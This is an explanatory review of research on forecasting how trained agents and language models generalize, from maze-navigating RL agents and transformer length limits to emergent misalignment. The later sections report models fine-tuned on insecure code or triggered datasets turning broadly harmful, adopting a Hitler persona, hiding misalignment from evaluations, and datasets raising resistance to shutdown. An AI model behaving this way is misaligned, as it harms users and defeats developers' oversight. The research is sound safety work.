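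If no other features have any value yet, a blue cross is worth 3.2 and a red ring 0.8. When a maze contains both, the probabilities that the agent reaches the cross, the ring or neither are proportional to e^3.2, e^0.8 and 1. The forecast is therefore that it will reach the blue cross 88 per cent of the time, the red ring 8 per cent and neither 4 per cent.

Now add a second stage with blue crosses, and give blue the same saliency as red. The blue cross is already worth 3.2, so training has to add only the missing 0.8. One-fifth of that goes to blue and four-fifths to cross:

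| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Red cross in total | Blue cross in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 0.80 | 0 | 3.20 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| Blue crosses | 0 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| Red crosses, then blue crosses | 0.80 | 0.16 | 3.84 | 4.64 | 4.00 |
| Blue crosses, then red crosses | 0.16 | 0.80 | 3.84 | 4.00 | 4.64 |

Red keeps its value through the second stage, and blue ends up with only a fifth of the value it would have gained without the first stage. The agent in the third row would prefer a red cross to the blue crosses it had just been trained on.

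The equation implies that if the agent trained on red crosses again in a third stage, their value would fall from 4.64 to 4. The Rescorla–Wagner equation predicts a similar decline in animals, and experiments have confirmed it. Brown and Young's pipelines stopped at two stages, so whether their agents would show this decline is unknown.

### Forecasting from one kind of training to another

S, τ and the starting value of the weights comprise 57 numbers, which Brown and Young chose to make the simulated preferences match the observed ones across all 298 agents. The fitted τ was 0.698, which implies that a fully trained agent reaches its goal about 81 per cent of the time.

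The fitted matrix also gives each feature a strength, measured by its diagonal entry in SSᵀ. The strengths were 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Red is stronger than diamond but weaker than cross, which is why agents trained on red diamonds turned out so differently from agents trained on red crosses. The off-diagonal entries show feature confusion, where training on one feature changes the value of another. Training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which no agent saw in training, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings.

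With these numbers, someone can forecast a new agent's preferences from only a description of its pipeline. Mini and colleagues, by contrast, derived their formula for the cheese-maze network by watching that same network in thousands of mazes. The forecaster still needs OOD tests, but can run them on other agents.

Brown and Young tested the forecasts in three ways. They left out a quarter of the pipelines at a time, fitted the model to one-stage pipelines and forecast two-stage ones, and fitted it to pipelines without distractors and forecast those with them. They also tried simplified or altered versions. The table shows the average gap between the forecast and observed frequencies, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect forecast:

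| Version | Pipelines left out at random | One stage → two stages | No distractors → distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds pairs of features, no confusion | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No feature confusion | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Counts only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

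The middle test is the most demanding because the model is fitted only to one-stage training, which never includes a change of goal. When pipelines are left out at random, they closely resemble some of those used for fitting, perhaps differing in a single colour. The model's forecasts were worse in the middle test than in the others, but their error was still only about half that of giving each goal equal odds.

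The accuracy of any forecast of this form is also limited. Brown and Young fitted separate feature values directly to each agent's observed choices, which a real forecaster couldn't do, and still had an average error of 0.125. If 0.125 is taken as the lowest achievable error, the full method achieved almost nine-tenths of the possible improvement over equal odds for pipelines left out at random.

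The model correctly identified the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of pairs in the data used for fitting, again excluding near-ties. The version that counts only the last stage was correct in 77.3 per cent. When Brown and Young considered only the cases where the agent reached one of the objects, the full method's accuracy fell to 79.0 per cent. This measure probably gives more weight to pairs that the agent mostly ignored, where its few choices are a noisy measure of its preference.

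Ignoring the order of the stages made almost no difference in the first test, even though order clearly affected some agents. The example above suggests why. If the two goals share no features and there is no feature confusion, the two projections don't interfere, and either order gives the same result. If the goals share a feature, order mainly affects the features they don't share. Training on red and blue crosses at the same time would give values of 0.44 for red, 0.44 for blue and 3.56 for cross. For most pairs, these values give much the same forecast as the third row of the table. The forecast is clearly different only when red competes with blue.

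The order of the stages mattered more in the test from one stage to two. The full method and the version that ignores order are the same model with only one stage, so the difference between 0.185 and 0.202 should come almost entirely from simulating the stages in sequence. Brown and Young think their equations may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

### Features, architectures and seeds

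The method can't represent any feature other than the ten colours and shapes its designers included, just as a list of candidate goals can't represent a goal that was left out. It also adds up the values of these features, so it can't describe an agent that wants red crosses but has no interest in other red objects or other crosses. When Brown and Young gave each agent a separate value for every object, the lowest possible error fell from 0.125 to 0.092, so additive values lose some information.

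An earlier experiment shows how a sensible list of features can miss what a network uses. Langosco and colleagues had trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agents generally went to the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated this with over 1,000 agents in simpler mazes, where training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours.

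Most of their agents also chose the yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line, but others trained in the same way still chose the gem. The likely explanation is that the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Some agents had apparently learned to find the yellow line through the green channel, where a green line is just as visible, and others through the red. The seeming preference for shape was mostly an arbitrary choice of channel. But this explained only part of the pattern, since an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

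Listing "yellow" as a feature for these agents would have been misleading. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each use a single channel, which probably leaves less room for this kind of ambiguity. The two studies' results also differ on whether colour or shape matters more, although both used convolutional networks. The fitted saliencies therefore can't simply be carried over to another environment. Brown and Young attribute shape's advantage to their type of network, and they tested only one network design and one training algorithm.

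The seed is a harder problem. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, and argue that their many similar pipelines partly make up for this. Similar pipelines can help estimate an average, but they don't show how much two agents with identical training would differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the difference can be large. In mazes with black backgrounds, agents trained on a yellow line split roughly evenly between leaning towards a red line and leaning towards a green one, although many had no strong preference. In another set of 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such variation as a general problem in reinforcement learning.

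Latent policy gradients give one forecast per pipeline, so all 512 of those agents would get the same forecast. An average may describe very few of the individual agents, as with the transformers that either learned addition or failed. Predicting the variation between agents as well would require fitting the method to several agents from each pipeline.

### Forecasting a shift before training

Training data can also support a forecast, without any record of how earlier agents behaved. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, to produce movements. One model learned from maze paths whose lengths were spread evenly over a chosen range. Each path it generated looked plausible, but too many of them were long. This differs from the failures in Brown and Young's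 mazes because the model isn't pursuing a wrong goal or responding to an unfamiliar input. It still departs from what the designers intended, in a way they might foresee.

The forecast is based on the errors diffusion models tend to make. To imitate these errors, Nishi and colleagues take each training path, replace small pieces with similar pieces from other paths, add some noise if necessary, and measure the length again. If the errors turn short paths into long ones more often than the reverse, the share of long paths will rise. For example, suppose half the training paths are short and half are long, and errors make 20 per cent of the short ones long but only 5 per cent of the long ones short. Then 57.5 per cent of the paths the model produces should be long.

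The size of the errors is harder to know in advance. In their main comparisons, Nishi and colleagues took it from the trained model, so those results aren't pure forecasts. For three artificial systems, they also made forecasts with no information from the model. They increased the simulated errors step by step and stopped where the predicted distribution first settled into a stable shape. Each system generates a sequence of numbers from a formula with one adjustable constant, and the question is how the model's output will be distributed over values of that constant. The table measures differences by the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal:

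| System | Shift from the intended distribution, in models from three seeds | Error of the forecast made without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Tent map | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Logistic map | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.04 |

The forecast captured most of the shift for the tent and logistic maps, which are simple formulas that can produce chaotic sequences. The sine-wave model barely shifted, so there was little to predict. The results are encouraging, but Nishi and colleagues seem to have devised the stopping rule after seeing how the predictions changed with the size of the errors, and they report these forecasts for only one trained model per system.

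Results varied by seed here too. With the error size taken from each trained model, the logistic-map forecast was off by 0.03 for one seed and by 0.10 and 0.11 for the other two. The actual shifts for those two were 0.13 and 0.16, so predicting no shift would have been only slightly worse. In the maze, a more realistic test, the forecasts were off by 0.11 to 0.18 when the actual shifts were 0.36 to 0.43. Nishi and colleagues found similar shifts in transformers and other kinds of generative model but made no forecasts for them, because that would require a separate description of how each kind tends to err.

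## How much of this carries over to large language models?

Brown and Young could describe every object in their mazes with ten features because they had chosen the objects themselves, and C-RASP can classify parity because parity has an exact definition. But researchers have no agreed list of the features that influence a chat model's answers, and nobody can write "be a helpful assistant" as a short counting program.

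It is also hard to say which inputs are OOD. Developers pretrain a model on an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Users can then type almost anything. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) leaves open which string lengths count as familiar to a pretrained model, even for a task as simple as copying, because that depends on what the model's training text contained.

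### Limits that survive pretraining

Veitsman and colleagues wanted to know whether pretraining removes the limits that C-RASP predicts. They used ten tasks, some of which involve copying a string and others finding the symbol to the left or right of a given one. The theory treats left and right as equally hard, and likewise copying forwards and backwards, so the ten tasks form five pairs:

| Pair of tasks | C-RASP program (with position tests)? | Fine-tuned model on longer strings |
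|---|---|---|
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | yes | perfect |
| Find the neighbour of a symbol that occurs once | yes | perfect |
| Find the neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence | yes | perfect |
| Find the neighbour of a symbol's last occurrence | no | made errors |
| Copy a string with repeated symbols | no | made errors |

The last column is for a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on strings of up to 100 symbols and tested on strings of 101 to 200. The C-RASP predictions were correct for all ten tasks. However, this is only one model, and the results include only runs that fitted their training data perfectly.

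The theory's predictions were less accurate for pretrained models that received only a prompt. Veitsman and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters strings of up to 50 symbols. The models copied repeated symbols forwards almost perfectly, although no program exists for that task. They did badly at finding the neighbour of a first occurrence, for which a program does exist. They were also consistently better at finding the symbol to the right of another than the symbol to its left, probably because pretraining strengthens induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy what came after it. Disabling these heads ruined forward copying and hardly affected backward copying, while disabling the heads that copy what came before had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between left and right.

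One prediction did hold for the prompted models. When a passage repeats a word with a different continuation each time, the word alone doesn't determine which continuation an induction head should copy, so Veitsman and colleagues expected copying errors to start at such words. When the models copied meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens, almost all the errors in every model started at these words. The prediction narrows down where an error can start, but the errors themselves looked random.

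### When writing out the steps helps

GPT-5 did far better in the seven-theory comparison when it could write out intermediate steps before answering. But *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* proves that such steps don't remove every limit on guaranteed length generalization. With a fixed alphabet and standard position encodings, C-RASP programs that write out their steps can still solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that shallow circuits with counting gates can solve.

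Most theorists believe that two tasks, working out whether a nested formula of "and", "or" and "not" is true and tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, there is some schedule of test lengths on which the idealized training procedure keeps failing at these tasks, however long its training examples become.

Two changes to the written steps remove this limit:

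- **Signposts.** Every memory cell gets its own unique marker, so the model can refer to a cell by name instead of by its position.
- **A log of changes.** The model records a cell's old and new values whenever they differ. Suppose a cell starts at 0. Finding its latest value would normally be a last-occurrence problem, which C-RASP can't solve. But the cell contains 1 exactly when the log shows one more change from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, and C-RASP can count those.

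With both changes, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and the guarantee of length generalization applies again. But the number of available markers has to grow with the size of the problem.

Small transformers trained on problems up to length 30 solved parity up to length 60 with the log of changes, but failed with ordinary written steps. Signposts extended the five-object task to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the log helped further. These figures come from the best three seeds, chosen partly for their accuracy on longer problems, so they don't show how often training succeeds. Numbered markers in the prompt also generally helped three pretrained models.

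Anyone applying these results to a deployed model would need to know how it will write out its steps. The theorem covers particular formats, and a model that isn't given a format may not use one of them.

### Surprises found by testing

We can specify the correct answers for copying and parity, but it is much harder to specify how a chat model should behave in general. Training on a narrow task can also change that behaviour in unexpected ways, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment when the model becomes harmful outside the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, such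 as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

The training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that harms people", much as the CoinRun levels fitted two goals. But Betley and colleagues distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralization, because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't seem to serve any goal.

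Nobody seems to have forecast emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues write that it surprised even researchers in the field, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery as an accident. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the exact rates of misalignment depend on which model judges the answers and where the threshold is set, and that two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

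Some of the same researchers reported stranger cases in "Weird generalization" in December 2025. In one, training on outdated names for birds made a model behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century (described in Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*). In another, the training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. The trained model behaved normally unless a question asked for that format, in which case it took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned. The researchers presumably suspected this might happen when they chose the 90 answers, but a suspicion isn't a forecast of how often it would happen.

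Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment without removing it. The table shows how often three models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and to questions with a cue from the training data:

| Training | Ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
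| GPT-4.1: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | at most 2.1% | 43.3% when the answer has to be a Python string |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users had requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentions a class |

Part of this was predictable. Betley and colleagues had already trained models on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, and found that they misbehaved most when a question resembled the training data. Fishing questions would therefore have been an obvious check after training on poisonous fish recipes.

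Other triggers would have been much harder to list. To suppress the Hitler persona, Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example, so that the model would attribute the odd answers to the instruction. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without it. With the instruction in the prompt, the rate was close to 100 per cent. But the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some seeds never produced the persona and others produced it up to 90 per cent of the time, so even someone who knew this trigger could only have estimated how likely the persona was to appear.

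### Persona vectors and their successors

These surprises have encouraged attempts to forecast a model's behaviour from its training data. An influential idea is the persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 in work with Anthropic. To find one for "evil", researchers run a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be kind, then subtract the average internal activity in the second case from that in the first. The result is a direction v in the space of possible activity. They can then measure how far a training example points that way before any fine-tuning:

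projection = (activity on the example · v) / length of v

Training on a dataset with unusually high projections onto a trait's persona direction should push the model towards that trait. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, cite this work as evidence that shifts along a persona direction can predict changes in behaviour. The directions also seem fairly durable. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early in pretraining can still steer the finished model.

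It is less clear that one direction can represent misalignment in general. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted directions from models that had already become misaligned. The directions from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model more misaligned. Listing "evil" as a feature may therefore be misleading, as listing "yellow" was for the agents that relied on one colour channel.

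For their own forecast, Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the original model's activity over the training prompts and measured how far the activity for each new prompt was from that average. After fine-tuning, closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is a strong relationship, but it overstates how well the method works, because they reported the best layer for each combination and averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts.

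Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate the effect of training. They added the average activity on the training data to an untrained model's activity while it answered questions. The datasets were meant to create a preference for something they never openly mentioned. For Qwen3-14B, the model named the favourite in this share of answers:

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
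|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close, the one for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York City was in the wrong direction. They also aren't pure forecasts, because Wang and colleagues tried different strengths for the added activity and reported the best result.

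### Reading the training data

The most careful test so far comes from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset will noticeably increase a certain failure, such as deception or flattering the user. Their forecaster combines four numbers in a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning scores into a probability:

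- how strongly the dataset pushes towards this failure, as judged by a language model that reads it;
- how strongly it pushes towards any failure;
- how often this failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how often the model already shows it.

The formula, fitted on 12 weaker models, had an AUROC of 0.80 when tested on five stronger ones with new datasets. Leading language models that only read examples and gave a probability had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65. The formula's average squared error was 0.134. About 22 per cent of the test cases had the failure, so always answering 22 per cent would have given an error of 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its error was 0.206, worse than the constant answer's.

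This is real progress, and like latent policy gradients, the method learns from how other models behaved after training. But Chen, Lee and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not match behaviour in open conversation, and they covered only fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples. Someone also has to name the failure before the forecaster can predict it, and nobody would have thought to ask beforehand whether training on bird names would produce a nineteenth-century persona.

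People find this kind of forecasting difficult too. Ye and colleagues used automated searches to find thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected side effects. They showed some to 21 machine-learning researchers, who had to choose a side effect from a list of eight. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because most datasets had several side effects.

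Always guessing that a dataset increased resistance to being shut down would have been right 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers were. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, and it named the specific effect each search had targeted in 57 per cent of trials, compared with 21 per cent for the researchers and 12.5 per cent for guessing. The searches favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so those of ordinary training data may be easier.

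### Forecasting how far a behaviour will spread

Other methods start from a behaviour that developers already know about. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave it in others. The two rates followed roughly the same line for all five models:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

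Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a rate of 50 per cent in medicine would imply 31 per cent elsewhere, and 84 per cent would imply 54 per cent.

When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and tested it on the fifth, it explained a median of 67 per cent of the variation for unsafe advice and 94 per cent for flattery. The forecaster still has to train the model and measure its behaviour in the first domain. The line can also change with the training method. Unsafe advice spread less when only the last three layers were trained than when only the first three were.

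Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ask whether a behaviour learned under one system prompt, the standing instruction that sets a chatbot's role, will appear under others. Their motivating case is a chatbot that began mentioning goblins in conversations where they didn't belong, after OpenAI had rewarded it for creature metaphors in a "nerdy" persona. They trained 120 models with different prompts, first measuring how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default. The further a prompt moved it, the more the behaviour stayed with that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer could use this measurement to choose a safer training prompt, but even the higher correlation accounts for only about half of the variation.

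### What developers learn from finished models

According to Chen, Lee and colleagues, developers today usually discover such failures by training a model and then auditing it. They may then add safety training, or trace the failure to particular examples and remove them. But Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic discovered only after deploying Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset of business skills had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic used this finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

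Testing a finished model doesn't require a theory of how it generalizes, but the tests can miss conditional misalignment if none of the questions contains the cue that triggers it. Repeatedly correcting the model can also make the tests less informative. Chen, Lee and colleagues warn that safety training can overfit to the evaluations that prompted it, and may teach a model to hide its misalignment.

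### Acting through readable code

Programs are easier to forecast than networks, so one could have a language model act by writing code. Veitsman and colleagues suggest something similar for copying long identifiers, where a single wrong character can matter. An ordinary copy command works at any length, with no need for a C-RASP program or a long training string. They point out that someone would still have to design a policy for when to use such tools. If the language model decides, it can fail to call the command or give it the wrong text.

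The case for code is strongest when a model writes a program once and people then use it many times. They can read it, prove things about it and refuse to run it, as with the steel-rolling controllers. The case is weaker for an agent that writes a new program for every request. People may be able to read each program before it runs, but predicting the next one still requires predicting what a neural network will do.

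Emergent misalignment illustrates the gap between reading a model's output and predicting its behaviour on other tasks. Betley and colleagues trained a model that wrote readable code, and a careful reviewer could have found the security holes in it. But the reviewer could not have predicted from the code that the same model would say humans should be enslaved by AI.
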